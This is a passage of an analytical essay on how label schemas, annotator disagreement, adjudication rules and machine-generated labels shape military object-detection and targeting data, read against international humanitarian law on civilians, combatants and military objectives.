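None of the criteria depends on a visible weapon. Clearing the enemy's mines or tapping its high command's phones can reach the threshold of harm. The experts the ICRC consulted discussed a civilian woman who repeatedly looked into a building where troops had taken cover, to show the attackers where they were. They thought that whether she was directly participating in hostilities depended on how important her information was to the attack, but a detector would have identified only an unarmed woman beside a building.

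Whether the driver of the covered pickup meets the second criterion depends on the delivery. If he is taking mortar rounds to a crew in action, the delivery may well be an integral part of the operation. If he is moving weapons between depots, with no particular operation under way, the guidance treats the work as part of the general war effort, and he keeps his protection. The truck could be a military objective in both cases because of its load. An image of it may therefore show a lawful target driven by a protected civilian, whom the attacker must count when judging whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive.

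The guidance adds a membership test for armed groups, whose fighters seldom wear uniforms or carry identity cards. For targeting purposes, someone belongs to such a group only if he has a "continuous combat function", meaning a lasting role that involves direct participation in hostilities. A recruit trained and equipped for this role may qualify before his first attack. Recruiters, financiers and propagandists do not qualify unless they also fight. The ICRC rejects family ties and "abstract affiliation" as tests because they invite error and abuse. A label such as "Hamas operative" could cover both people who meet the membership test and people who do not.

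The ICRC's guidance on direct participation does not bind states, and some lawyers think it is too restrictive. Krebsbach's *Totality of the Circumstances* (2017) argues that it gives humanitarian concerns too much weight against military necessity and recognises too few acts as direct participation. If one labelling team counts a weapons smuggler as a member of an armed group and another follows the ICRC, they will label the same person differently even if they agree on the facts. In a training set that combines both teams' labels, their legal disagreement would become label noise.

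### Five hard cases

A farmer with a rifle is a civilian unless he belongs to an armed force or group, or is taking a direct part in hostilities. If he carries the rifle to protect his sheep from thieves, there is no belligerent nexus. If he fires on a passing patrol, the soldiers may attack him while he does so, but he regains his protection once he has stopped fighting and gone back to his field. The ICRC rejects treating a farmer who does this every week as a permanent target, though it cites an Israeli High Court ruling for a similar argument. It reasons that soldiers could not reliably know that a civilian who is not fighting now has fought repeatedly and intends to do so again. An annotator working from one frame can fairly label the farmer "armed person" but not "fighter", because the second label would need a start time and an end time that the annotator doesn't know.

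Correctly labelling a wounded or surrendering soldier as a combatant does not establish that he may be attacked. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I forbids attacking him if he is in the enemy's power, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or cannot defend himself because of his wounds, provided he refrains from hostile acts and does not try to escape. The rule protects anyone whom the attacker recognises, or should recognise in the circumstances, as being in this position. A schema with only "combatant" and "civilian" cannot represent a combatant who may not be attacked. Adding classes such as "person lying down" and "person with raised hands" may alert an operator, but a man lying on the ground may be wounded, asleep or aiming a rifle, and a soldier can drop his weapon seconds after a system has labelled him.

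Police officers are different because analysts can know in advance whether their force is part of the armed forces. Police are ordinarily civilians, even though many carry guns and wear uniforms. A state can incorporate an armed police force into its armed forces, but Article 43 requires it to notify the other parties. Incorporation applies to a whole force and can be found in documents, so analysts could record it under the force's name with a date and a source. They could not safely train a detector to recognise it, because the detector would learn the uniform and apply the same label to any other force that dresses similarly. An officer in a civilian force can still lose protection by taking a direct part in hostilities, but only evidence about that officer's own conduct can establish this.

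A bridge that carries both armies and local traffic is easy to recognise from above, but whether it is a military objective depends on what destroying it would achieve at the time. If enemy reinforcements need it tonight, destroying it may offer a definite advantage. A week later the enemy may have another crossing, or the attacker's own troops may need this one. Planners often call such objects "dual-use", but under Article 52 an object is either a military objective or a civilian one. If the bridge is a military objective, planners still have to weigh the expected harm to civilians. A database can permanently record that the object is a bridge, along with its coordinates and load limit, but its status as a military objective is a judgement about a particular plan on a particular day.

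A school beside a base keeps its protection, since being close to a military objective does not make a building one. Article 52 presumes that a school is not in military use, and rebutting the presumption takes information about what is happening inside that building. A label can record that a building is a school reasonably well if it includes a date, because buildings change occupants. RecentlyHeard's *A Tragedy In Iran Might Persuade Hegseth To Change Course* cites defence officials as saying that Iran's military had once occupied the school building in Minab. The outline can cause as much trouble as the word. If annotators draw one box round the whole site and label it "military compound", the data no longer identifies the school separately, and everyone who later uses the box inherits the mistake.

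### How fine the classes are, and what they leave out

The xView schema of 2018 is an old but readable example of these choices. Its classes cover aircraft, road and rail vehicles, ships, engineering machines and buildings. It has no classes for tanks, missile launchers or people. Most of the names describe appearance or type, but "ferry" and "fishing vessel" are functions that annotators inferred from a ship's shape, "construction site" is an activity, and "damaged building" is a condition. This mixture does little harm in a public research dataset. In a naval system, a fishing boat laying mines would still match the "fishing vessel" class, and a user who assumed from the label that the boat was fishing would be wrong.

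Finer classes record more detail, but each has fewer examples, and annotators confuse similar classes more often. Coarse classes are easier to apply consistently, but they hide important differences, such as that between an ambulance and a troop carrier when both are labelled "vehicle". xView's parent categories are a sensible compromise, but only if engineers keep track of which classes are parents during training. If they treat "truck" as a separate class from "pickup truck", the model learns that the two are mutually exclusive, even though every pickup is a truck.

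Engineers normally train a detector to ignore everything in an image that has no label, so an object outside the schema becomes background, like grass or tarmac. Military sponsors list what they want to find, which tends to mean weapons, vehicles and fortifications. Ambulances, shelters and water tanks may have no class. A detector can never report a red cross on a roof if its developers did not include that class, though it may miss one even if they did. The duty to check for special protection is a reason to include such objects even if no commander has asked to find them.

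### Unknown objects and open-set recognition

Many classifiers work from a closed list and must place every object in one of its classes. The model gives each class a raw score, and a formula converts these scores into shares that add up to 1. Suppose the list contains only "truck", "bus" and "tank", and the camera films a combine harvester, a type of object that was not in the training data. If the raw scores are 2, 1 and 0, the usual formula turns them into about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the system displays any label that scores above 0.5, the screen shows "truck". The score of 0.67 means only that the harvester looks more like a truck than like a bus or a tank, because the list has no option for "none of these".

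Some detectors score each class separately, so every score can be low. The harvester may then fall below the threshold and not appear on the operator's screen. Failing to show an unfamiliar missile launcher can be as serious as misleading an operator by labelling a harmless machine as a truck.

Open-set recognition models are designed to classify familiar objects and reject unfamiliar ones. The simplest method rejects an object if its highest class score is low. Another rejects an object if it is far from the training examples in the model's internal representation, where similar images are close together. Developers can also collect miscellaneous objects and train the model to recognise them as an extra class, "other".

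All three methods have trouble with unfamiliar objects that resemble familiar ones. A new launcher on an ordinary truck chassis will probably score highly as a truck and lie close to the trucks in the training data. An "other" class helps with the kinds of object that developers thought to include, which leaves out the most surprising ones. Researchers usually test these methods by withholding some classes of a dataset from training and checking whether the model rejects them. A good result is encouraging, but an adversary's next vehicle may be closer to a known class than any of the withheld classes were. The public accounts of Maven give no figures for how its models handle objects outside their classes.

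Screening for objects that belong to no class on the list is harder when they are rare, because most of the objects a system rejects can then be familiar ones. If 100 of 10,000 vehicles are unlisted, a system that correctly rejects 90 per cent of them and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the rest would send 585 vehicles to analysts. Only 90 of these would be unlisted, and the other ten unlisted vehicles would still be given a label from the list. A stricter setting would catch more of those ten but send more vehicles to analysts.

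Newer models that match images with free text are less restricted by a closed list, since a user can type "truck with covered load" without waiting for a new class. But the user's words then serve as the schema, and no guidelines define them. If the user types "military vehicle", the model relies on what its training data associated with the phrase, and the staff may not know what that was.

An "unknown" label is useful in the training data too, provided that annotators can say why they chose it. If the image is too blurred, they need a better image. If the object matches no class, the schema needs a new one, and if two experts disagree, it may need a clearer definition. A single "unknown" label for all three cases preserves the doubt but doesn't show how to resolve it. Managers can reasonably limit the label's use, since annotators may choose it to avoid difficult work, but removing it would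 force guesses into the data.

An "unknown" class also matters legally, because a commander can apply the Protocol's rules of doubt only if he knows that there is doubt. If an annotator guessed, a reviewer recorded the guess as a firm label and the model reproduced it with a high score, the commander sees no reason for doubt. If the screen showed "unknown person" instead, the existing rule would tell him to treat the person as a civilian. An unknown object is harder, because the Protocol's presumption covers only things normally dedicated to civilian purposes, and someone must know roughly what the object is before applying it.

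### "The detector only names objects"

Defence officials often answer such concerns by saying that software identifies things and people decide what to attack. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that a Pentagon official told Bloomberg the department's AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

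Many classes identify a type of object and leave its legal status open. When a detector reports "truck" or "T-72", an officer who has other intelligence and enough time can determine that status. Such a detector may also protect civilians by finding a bus that a tired analyst would have missed.

The answer fails when the class already contains the judgement. Whether "military vehicle" does so depends on the labelling guidelines. If they limit it to tanks, armoured carriers and launchers, an annotator can apply it from a clear image. If they also include covered pickups in convoy, the officer starts from a conclusion that looks like an observation. A reviewer can test any class by asking whether its label would still be correct if the owner used the object differently. If a pickup truck carrying ammunition were used to carry food instead, "pickup truck" would still be correct but "ammunition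 truck" would not.

Commanders reasonably object to keeping such judgements out of the schema, because a map of four thousand trucks is of little use to staff who want to know which ones supply the enemy. An analyst can record suspected ammunition without making it a detector class, by entering it in a separate field beside the detection, with the source and date. This takes longer, and in a fast operation some trucks would get away before anyone filled in the field.

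That delay will be harder to defend as software takes on more of the process. According to the same NDTV report, unpublished targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". If a detection can start an action by itself, the action may already be under way when the officer first sees the word "military".

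## How annotators apply definitions, and where they disagree

Two annotators can follow the same guidelines and label the same image differently. Sometimes one has made a mistake that more training would prevent. In other cases, the image lacks the information needed to choose a label or the definition does not settle the case, and training can only teach both annotators to make the same guess. Disagreement can therefore reveal faults in a label schema, if someone finds its cause before adjudication removes it from the record.

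### Poor images and missing context

Suppose a satellite image shows a vehicle partly hidden by trees. One annotator sees a long shape above the chassis and records a rocket launcher, while another takes the shape for a crane and records a truck. Training both to read shadows, wheel spacing and tyre tracks will settle some of these cases. In the rest, the camera did not capture enough detail, so annotators need a better image or a label for "cannot tell".

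Some of the most detailed measurements of this problem come from disaster relief. *Looks Can be Deceiving* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2026) examines labels for building damage after hurricanes and other disasters, based on images from drones, crewed aircraft and satellites at about 3, 15 and 30 centimetres per pixel respectively. A review committee changed 25 per cent of the annotators' first labels for crewed-aircraft images and 37 per cent for satellite images. Annotators did not slow down for the blurrier images, spending a median of 2 seconds per building outline on drone images and 1.7 seconds on satellite images.

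Nearly all the annotators were school students with about seven minutes of instruction and 45 minutes of supervised work, so trained analysts would probably do better. Resolution may not explain the whole gap, because the three kinds of imagery also covered different disasters and had mostly different annotators. But careful review does not remove the disagreement. *Now you see it, Now you don't* (Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) compared reviewed labels for 15,814 buildings that both drones and satellites had photographed. The labels differed for 29 per cent of the buildings, and the satellite labels showed less damage overall. Without inspections on the ground, the researchers could not tell which labels were right. Military analysts make a similar judgement after an air strike, when they decide whether a building has been destroyed or needs hitting again.

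Annotators also overlook objects. *Performance of Human Annotators in Object Detection and Segmentation* (Blushtein-Livnon, Svoray and Dorman, 2024) reports an experiment with 25 annotators in which misses outnumbered false alarms in every set-up. Annotators were less accurate when objects were scattered over a wide area than when they were close together. A single launcher in a large stretch of desert is therefore particularly hard to label reliably.

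Annotators also disagree when they have seen different material. One may see a still image of a parked truck, while another has watched the previous minute of video, in which men loaded long crates into it. If the schema includes "ammunition truck", they may well choose different labels without either being careless. The team has to show both annotators the same material or remove the class that requires the extra information, because training does not help with this kind of disagreement.

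Annotation software can also remove context. In the disaster project, the software cut the images into square tiles, so annotators saw 74,128 buildings as 153,178 pieces. An annotator who sees only the intact half of a building cannot know that the other half has collapsed.

### Vague guidelines and unknown purposes

When guidelines are vague, annotators have to invent their own rules. If they must label covered pickups in a convoy as "military vehicle", one annotator may count any three pickups on the same road as a convoy, while another may require five driving close together. Training can remove this disagreement once someone has chosen the number and the distance. But if an instructor makes that choice and never writes it down, the next group of trainees may learn a different rule.

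Annotators also need to know what the labels are for. A burnt-out tank should count as a tank if an army wants to estimate enemy losses, but not if it wants to find tanks that can still fight. Annotators who don't know the purpose will disagree about wrecks even if they are good at recognising tanks. A short briefing solves this. If the purpose is secret, the guidelines can still include a rule for wrecks.

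*Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) examines labelling for self-driving cars. It draws on 19 interviews with 20 specialists from six companies and four research institutes in Europe, including the UK, and identifies 18 types of error, grouped under completeness, accuracy and consistency. The problems mentioned most often were missing feedback loops and selection bias under completeness, insufficient guidance under accuracy, and ambiguous instructions under consistency. A perception expert at an annotation company said that annotators should not have to read 140 pages to understand their guidelines. A machine-learning expert reported that annotators said they could do better if they knew what the labels would be used to train.

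A companion paper, *RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025), focuses on the instructions and identifies five challenges: unusual cases, ambiguity, changing requirements, inconsistency, and shortages of money, staff, time and suitable tools. Gaps in the coverage of unusual cases came up in 16 of the 19 interviews. One interviewee said manual checks had been cut from 10 to 5 per cent of the labels, and another could not trace which version of the annotations had caused which problem. The two papers have identical participant tables, so they appear to analyse the same interviews and do not independently confirm each other.

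These findings apply best to defence work that is organised in a similar way. Car makers pass their requirements through several suppliers, and one researcher said the instructions could be incomplete or altered by the time they reached annotators. An agency that buys labels through a main contractor and its partners runs the same risk. Another interviewee had used an American list of classes that did not include trams. A list written for one theatre of war could have similar gaps when used in another.

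The comparison with driving data is weaker for the labels themselves. Most driving classes describe things a camera can see, a company can send a car back for a better view, and pedestrians do not disguise themselves to deceive a detector. The interviews also record what specialists considered important, not how often errors occur, and Saeeda and colleagues dropped problems that came up three times or fewer. That is reasonable for a general list, but some of the rarest errors could be the most serious in a targeting system.

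### Differing expertise

A newcomer who sees a turret and a long barrel may label a vehicle as a tank when an artillery specialist would recognise a self-propelled howitzer. Training reduces this kind of disagreement more than any other, because the image shows enough to identify the vehicle and the specialist already knows how to do so. Manzini and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 50 people labelling land cover in satellite images, which found that dedicated training improved accuracy.

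Blushtein-Livnon and colleagues, however, found that experts did not improve annotation quality in their experiment, and that giving experts' answers double weight did not help either. Recognising a howitzer may require more specialist knowledge than their tasks did. Still, a team that plans to let its senior analyst overrule the other annotators could first test whether that analyst is more accurate on the relevant classes.

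There is much less public evidence about trained military analysts. The US Army took an interest in their disagreements long ago, and its personnel research office published *The Use of Teams in Image Interpretation*, a report by Doten, Cockrell and Sadocca on information exchange, confidence and resolving disagreements. But the public accounts of Maven give no agreement rates for its annotators, so outsiders cannot tell how often professional analysts disagree compared with the students in the disaster project.

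### Questions with no single right answer

Suppose a video shows a man standing on a roof with a radio while soldiers pass below. One analyst labels him a spotter for the enemy and another labels him a bystander. Both have watched the whole video, but it does not show what he is saying or to whom. More information might settle the disagreement, but if the label is a legal category, the analysts may still disagree about what the law requires.

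Training can make analysts agree in such cases, but only by giving them a convention. If an instructor tells them to label anyone on a roof with a radio as a spotter, they will do so consistently and their measured agreement will be high, but they will know no more about the man than before. Whoever wrote the rule has made the decision for the annotators, and users of the data need to know that.

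### An audit of definitions for conflict events

When a label looks wrong, the fault may lie with the annotator, the written definition or the reference label used for comparison. Tai and Li propose a way to tell these apart in *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026). They tried it on two published codebooks (social scientists call a schema together with its guidelines a codebook). One is used to sort news reports about political violence in Pakistan into twelve types of event.

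A language model applied the codebook to 573 reports that human coders had already labelled. Tai and Li found the categories where its labels differed most from the human ones and read five to ten reports for each major pattern of error. They decided whether each pattern came from the model, a fixable defect in the codebook, doubtful human labels, or a question that could not be settled from the existing definitions. They rewrote only the defective entries and tested the new wording on 1,045 other reports.

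Government attacks on civilians stood out as a category because the model found only 46 per cent of the reports with that label. When Tai and Li read the reports, they found opposite reference labels on what they call near-identical accounts of security forces destroying suspected militants' houses or hideouts. They list six examples, none of which mentions casualties or an exchange of fire. Three are labelled as attacks on civilians and three as attacks on non-state combatants. Two of the six concern the same part of the Mohmand region. The one about troops demolishing suspects' houses is labelled an attack on civilians, and the one about jets and helicopters bombing suspects' hideouts is labelled an attack on combatants.

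The original coders may have shared an unwritten rule that treated air strikes as combat and demolitions as action against civilians. All three reports in the combatant category describe attacks from the air, while the three in the civilian category describe operations by police or security forces and mention no aircraft. Six examples are too few to establish this, and the method of attack is weak evidence of who owned the buildings. Someone who has only the label cannot tell whether it reflects the victims' status, the weapon used or a coder's mistake. An armed force that trained a system on such data would face the same uncertainty.

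Revising the codebook helped where its wording was at fault. The original entry for "other" mainly covered whatever did not fit elsewhere, and the entry for assassination included any body found with bullet wounds. Tai and Li gave "other" explicit conditions and limited assassination to cases where the report shows that someone singled out the victim. They measured the effect with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's uses of a label that match the reference labels with the share of reference cases the model finds. For "other", the score on the new reports rose from 0.43 to 0.54.

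The revision did not fix the category for attacks on civilians. Tai and Li left its entry unchanged because they blamed the reference labels and did not want to rewrite a definition merely to reproduce them. The model found about 26 of the 78 test reports with this label before the other entries changed, and about 20 afterwards. The average score across all twelve categories rose only from 0.731 to 0.734. Tai and Li caution that a higher score shows only closer agreement with the existing labels, and that the new definitions could still be wrong.

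Their other codebook covers how national leaders claim credit for decisions at EU summits. Its original coders reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.78 after several rounds of training and refinement, but independent coders who worked from the published text reached only about 0.43. Part of the definition the original coders used was probably explained in training but never written into the codebook. If an armed force changes its labelling contractor, the new annotators receive the codebook but not the training their predecessors had.

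### What Cohen's kappa measures

Annotators who label mostly civilian traffic will often agree even if they are guessing, because "civilian" is nearly always correct. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring agreement beyond what chance would produce. In the following invented example, two annotators label 1,000 vehicles.

| | Second annotator: military | Second annotator: civilian | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
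| First annotator: military | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| First annotator: civilian | 20 | 880 | 900 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

The two annotators agree on 940 of the 1,000 vehicles, or 94 per cent. The first labels 10 per cent of the vehicles military and the second 8 per cent. If they had assigned labels at random in these proportions, both would have chosen "military" for 0.10 × 0.08 = 0.8 per cent of the vehicles and "civilian" for 0.90 × 0.92 = 82.8 per cent, so they would have agreed on 83.6 per cent by chance.

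Kappa divides the agreement they achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved:

kappa = (0.94 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836) = 0.104 / 0.164 ≈ 0.63

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. A well-known rule of thumb from the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch describes values from 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial". Yet the two annotators agreed on only 60 of the 120 vehicles that at least one of them called military, the class that matters most to a commander.

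Kappa also depends on the mix of images. If the team removes 800 of the vehicles that both annotators called civilian, the same 60 disputes remain, but raw agreement falls to 70 per cent, chance agreement to 50 per cent and kappa to 0.40. A contractor could raise kappa by adding images of obviously civilian traffic. A buyer given only an overall kappa cannot detect this and needs the full table of agreements and disagreements for each pair of classes.

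Even researchers who study annotation can misread kappa. Saeeda and colleagues checked how consistently two of them had coded the interviews, and reported that a kappa of 0.8 corresponded to 80 per cent agreement. With two equally common labels, a kappa of 0.8 would mean 90 per cent agreement, and 80 per cent agreement would give a kappa of 0.6.

### Deciding which label to record

The 60 disputed vehicles in the example need labels before engineers can use them in ordinary supervised training. If the adjudication rule is that a vehicle is military when either annotator says so, the training set contains 120 military vehicles. If both annotators must say so, it contains 60, and the disputed vehicles are labelled civilian. The team could also discard the disputed vehicles, which would leave 60 military and 880 civilian examples and no difficult ones.

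All these rules use the same images and answers, so choosing between them is a policy decision about which mistakes to risk. A model trained under the "either" rule will tend to label more vehicles as military, which may suit a tool that suggests images for analysts to examine. For a tool that nominates targets, the "both" rule is closer to the legal presumption of civilian status, but it makes the model more likely to miss a threat to soldiers or civilians. Someone responsible for the system's use should make this choice, though in practice a data manager may make it by accepting a default setting.

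When annotators on the disaster project gave conflicting labels to pieces of the same building, the software recorded the most severe damage by default. This was a sensible precaution for people looking for collapsed houses, but Manzini and colleagues acknowledge that it biased the labels towards more severe damage before the committee saw them. In military data, the same rule would label a whole building a "military facility" because one annotator had given that label to one part of it.

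**Majority vote** is the simplest rule for settling disagreements among three or more annotators. It filters out individual slips and requires no senior staff, but it multiplies the cost of every label. It also misses objects that most annotators overlook. Suppose three annotators work independently, and each spots 60 per cent of the launchers and wrongly reports one in 5 per cent of the images without launchers. By majority vote, the team would record about 65 per cent of the launchers, with false alarms in fewer than 1 per cent of the images without them. If one report were enough, the team would record about 94 per cent of the launchers, but the false alarm rate would rise to about 14 per cent.

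**Expert review** makes better use of scarce analysts, particularly if they see only the difficult cases. For *BD-SAT* (2024), a land-cover dataset for the Dhaka region of Bangladesh, two groups labelled the images separately. Experts then settled every disagreement and checked 10 per cent of the area on which the groups agreed. They confirmed more than 98 per cent of the checked labels in every class. Under this method, experts would review the 60 disputes among the 1,000 vehicles and 94 of the agreed cases. If both annotators had mistaken the same 20 military vehicles for civilian ones, the experts would see only about two of them on average.

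Reviewers who see the first annotator's answer may also be too ready to accept it. After a single reviewer had checked the disaster labels, the committee still changed 7 per cent of those for drone images, 14 per cent for images from crewed aircraft and 21 per cent for satellite images. The committee kept most of the reviewers' own corrections (83 per cent for crewed aircraft and 77 per cent for satellites), and most of its changes were to labels that the reviewer had left alone. This fits the finding by Blushtein-Livnon and colleagues that independent answers combined by majority vote were more accurate than one person's work checked by a second. Committee members can discuss hard cases, unlike annotators whose independent answers are combined by vote, but discussion takes more time and a senior member may dominate it. The committee's decisions were also the standard of comparison in the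 disaster project, so the figures do not measure how often the committee was wrong.

**The Dawid-Skene method**, which the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979, estimates how reliable each annotator is without knowing the correct labels. It starts with a rough guess at the labels, such as the majority vote, and uses this guess to estimate how often each annotator confuses one class with another. It then uses those error rates to calculate new probabilities for the labels, and repeats the two calculations until the results stop changing.

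The method can side with a minority. Suppose 10 per cent of vehicles are military. Anna recognises 90 per cent of them and wrongly calls 1 per cent of civilian vehicles military, while Ben and Carl each recognise 50 per cent and wrongly flag 5 per cent. Anna says "military" and the others say "civilian". The two possibilities have these weights:

- military: 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.0225
- civilian: 0.90 × 0.01 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.0081

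The probability that the vehicle is military is therefore 0.0225 / (0.0225 + 0.0081), or about 73 per cent, although a majority vote would record it as civilian.

This makes good use of annotators with different skills, but it requires several people to label many of the same images. The standard version also assumes that every object has one correct label and that annotators make mistakes independently. If Ben and Carl follow the same bad guideline on covered pickups and Anna does not, the calculation may treat their agreement as evidence of skill and Anna's correct answers as errors. If the question has no single right answer, the method will still return a probability for each available label.

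**Soft labels** keep the spread of opinions. If three of five analysts call a vehicle military, its label is 0.6 for "military" and 0.4 for "civilian". Engineers can then train the model to reproduce these proportions, so that it tends to give less extreme scores to vehicles that divide analysts. In the two-annotator example, 60 vehicles would have a value of 1 for "military", 880 would have 0, and the 60 disputed vehicles would have 0.5 instead of being assigned to one class.

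Soft labels also need several annotators for each image, and many tools and tests are designed for a single answer. Users can easily misread soft labels too. A value of 0.6 means that three out of five analysts chose the label, not that there is a 60 per cent chance the vehicle is military. All five might label a covered pickup "civilian" because none of them can see the mortar rounds under the tarpaulin. A value of 0.5 also does not show why the analysts disagreed. As with an "unknown" label, users can learn the reasons only if the analysts record them, which takes a few more seconds per vehicle.

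## Labels made by machines and by operators' clicks

Having five analysts label every vehicle costs five times as much as having one, and armed forces already collect more imagery than their analysts can look at. NGA director Michele Bredenkamp told a House subcommittee in *Defense Intelligence Enterprise Posture* (2026) that the volume of data the agency takes in will more than triple by fiscal year 2032. Developers therefore increasingly let software produce the labels. People may check the results, but the software's initial labels often depend on definitions that nobody on the project wrote.

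### Pre-labelling

In pre-labelling, an existing model proposes boxes and classes for new images, and annotators then accept, correct or delete them and add any objects the model missed. The initial labels therefore follow the class definitions in that model's training data, and annotators change them only where they notice a problem. If an earlier team counted covered pickups in convoy as military vehicles, the new annotators will see such pickups already labelled that way, even if their own guidelines have dropped the rule.

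Cook and Klawa cite a 2021 labelling assistant by Haider and Michahelles that reportedly let people label two to six times faster than by hand, at equivalent quality. Suppose that labelling a vehicle by hand takes 30 seconds. Labelling 10,000 vehicles would then take about 83 hours by hand, or about 21 hours at four times the speed. If the model proposes the wrong class for 1,000 of those vehicles and annotators correct 700, the other 300 errors remain in the labels.

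People working from scratch might make just as many mistakes, but probably across several classes. The errors inherited from the proposals may nearly all involve covered pickups, and a model learns a repeated error more easily than scattered ones. The team could use about eight of the 62 hours it saved to have other annotators label 1,000 of the vehicles without seeing the proposals. This would reveal about 30 of the inherited errors, enough to show which class they mostly affect.

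Cook and Klawa recommend a more selective version, in which experts label the ambiguous, novel or high-risk images. Engineers then compare the experts' labels with the model's proposals before retraining the model. In their example, the model has mistaken a rare surveillance aircraft, partly hidden on a desert airstrip, for a cargo plane. An expert would review that image before a clear picture of an airliner.

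This approach relies heavily on the model having low confidence or on people disagreeing with it. If a model gives covered pickups the wrong label with high confidence and annotators adopt that label, neither signal appears. Cook and Klawa treat falling disagreement as one sign that a round of labelling has worked, but disagreement also falls when annotators stop checking the model's labels.

### Whether people correct the model

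*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* tests this directly. The 2025 experiment used 200 quotes from each of two collections, and five crowd workers labelled each quote from a written list. A control group saw no suggestions, a second group saw tags suggested by GPT-4 or Llama listed below each quote, and a third saw labels already highlighted in the interface. A further condition tested whether it mattered that annotators knew the source of the suggestions.

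The workers adopted the suggestions often enough to change the overall mix of labels. They were more confident in their answers than the control group but no faster. Language models also scored better against labels that people had produced with a model's help.

The questions were subjective, with several defensible answers, and the annotators were not trained analysts. The result therefore applies better to labels such as "threat" than to labels such as "railcar", where an analyst can see that a proposed label is wrong. Reviewers in the disaster-damage project were also too ready to accept labels made by other people, so the problem is not limited to labels made by machines.

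One remedy is to hide the model's answer until the annotator has given one. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a paper on inferring speakers' attributes from text in several languages, uses this order to avoid anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. After annotators had labelled more than 10,000 items, an expert reviewed a subset chosen for disagreement. In several cases the model's answer reflected a clue that people had missed. For example, the model inferred that a speaker was vegetarian from the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!"

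This keeps the model's help but gives up most of the time saved, since people still label everything. A review of disagreements also misses cases where the annotator and the model made the same mistake.

### Pseudo-labels from a larger model

Pseudo-labels are model outputs that engineers use as training labels without having annotators confirm each one. The model is often a large vision-language model, which has learned to connect images with text. Cook and Klawa describe a 2025 method by Nagase and colleagues that trains a small detector on labels from several such models, including GLIP and Grounding DINO, with no new manual annotation.

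An engineer supplies unlabelled images and a phrase such as "military truck". Large models search each image, and altered copies of it, and draw boxes around regions that match the phrase. The software adjusts the models' scores to make them more comparable, and the remaining boxes become training data for a small detector. The detector can run on modest hardware, which makes the method attractive for drones.

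The engineer chooses the phrase, but the large models' training data largely determine what it covers. If captions on the web often call any green lorry a "military truck", the small detector may learn to do the same. Using several large models helps with accidental errors but helps less with this one, because models trained on similar captions can all make it. Cook and Klawa note that the method still needs confidence measures and validation. A validation team would have to label some images independently to find out what "military truck" had come to mean.

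### Language models that apply a codebook

Language models can do the same work on text. The developer gives the model a codebook and a document, such as a field report or an intercepted message, and the model returns a label and sometimes a short reason. In principle, the people who wrote the codebook have defined the category.

Earlier research cited by Tai and Li suggests that a model may respond more to a label's name than to its definition. Their codebook audit tests for this by replacing every class name with a code such as "L001", leaving the definitions unchanged and running the model again. If a class's score changes, the name was affecting the answers. The test could show whether the word "military" in "military-age male" leads a model to choose that class more often than its definition justifies. A changed score does not prove that the name is wrong, since a good name can help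 a model understand a poor definition.

Changing the model can also change what a category covers. Tai and Li compared Llama with another language model, Gemma, and found that some codebook improvements worked for both, while the effects of others depended on the model. An agency that replaces its language model may therefore get different labels from the same codebook. It would need to repeat its checks, even if the new model performs better on general tests.

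The reasons a model gives for its labels are a limited safeguard. Tai and Li treat them only as supplementary information about the model's behaviour. A plausible reason for calling a message hostile does not show that the model followed the written rule, and a reviewer who reads the reason first may find it harder to judge the message independently.

### Synthetic images

A computer program generates both a synthetic image and its label. With a conventional graphics program, developers supply three-dimensional models of vehicles, a landscape, weather and a camera position. The program produces an image and, because it placed the vehicles, an exact box for each one, so annotators don't have to guess where a hidden bumper ends.

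The person who names the three-dimensional models defines the classes. Suppose that person creates two identical covered pickups and calls one "pickup truck" and the other "ammunition truck". Every label will be correct within the program, where the second truck carries ammunition by definition. But the trucks look the same in the images, so a detector trained on them can do no better than chance unless it learns some accidental clue, such as the road where the developer put the ammunition trucks.

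Image generators that work from written descriptions can also produce mislabelled pictures. A developer may ask for "a T-72 in snow" and store the picture under that label, but the generator may have drawn another tank's turret. An expert has to check the picture, which removes part of the saving.

Synthetic images are most useful for objects that armed forces seldom photograph, such as a new launcher. NGA's undated page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists exploring "synthetic learning and labeling" among the agency's aims. It does not describe how the agency would make the images or check them against real ones.

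### What machine labels do well

A model with fixed settings can give the same image the same label every time, while human annotators get tired and new recruits learn different unwritten rules. The model's errors also tend to be repeatable, so an auditor who finds one can search for others like it. But disagreement among annotators reveals unclear definitions, which a single model's consistent labels can hide. Comparing labels from two different models, or from the same model with a slightly reworded definition, recovers some of that information.

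Speed matters for more than cost, because without automated tools many images would get no human attention. In March 2026 the NGA's deputy director, Brett Markham, told a House subcommittee that such tools, including change detection and pattern recognition, did about 30 per cent of basic analytic work. In the same testimony, *National Security Space Programs* (2026), he said that commands had reported cuts of as much as 80 per cent in the time needed to detect objects of interest. These are the agency's own figures, given while Congress was considering its budget, and they do not measure accuracy.

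The strongest argument for machine labelling is that an agency that can relabel its archive quickly has less reason to keep a bad definition. Suppose a legal adviser limits "military vehicle" to vehicles built for military use after annotators have applied a broader definition to 100,000 images. Annotators spending 30 seconds on each image would need more than 800 hours to recheck them. A model that handles one image a second would finish in about 28 hours, and the team could keep both sets of labels and examine every vehicle whose class had changed.

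The new definition must depend on something visible, though, because no model can identify from old photographs which covered pickups carried mortar rounds. A detector trained only on the broad class also can't apply the narrower one, so the team would need new examples or a model that can follow the new wording.

In their own experiments, Cook and Klawa found that models trained on 20 to 40 per cent of a curated dataset matched or outperformed models trained on all of it. If that holds for a military dataset, a team could also save time by labelling fewer images, and could give people longer to examine each one.

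### When an operator's click becomes a label

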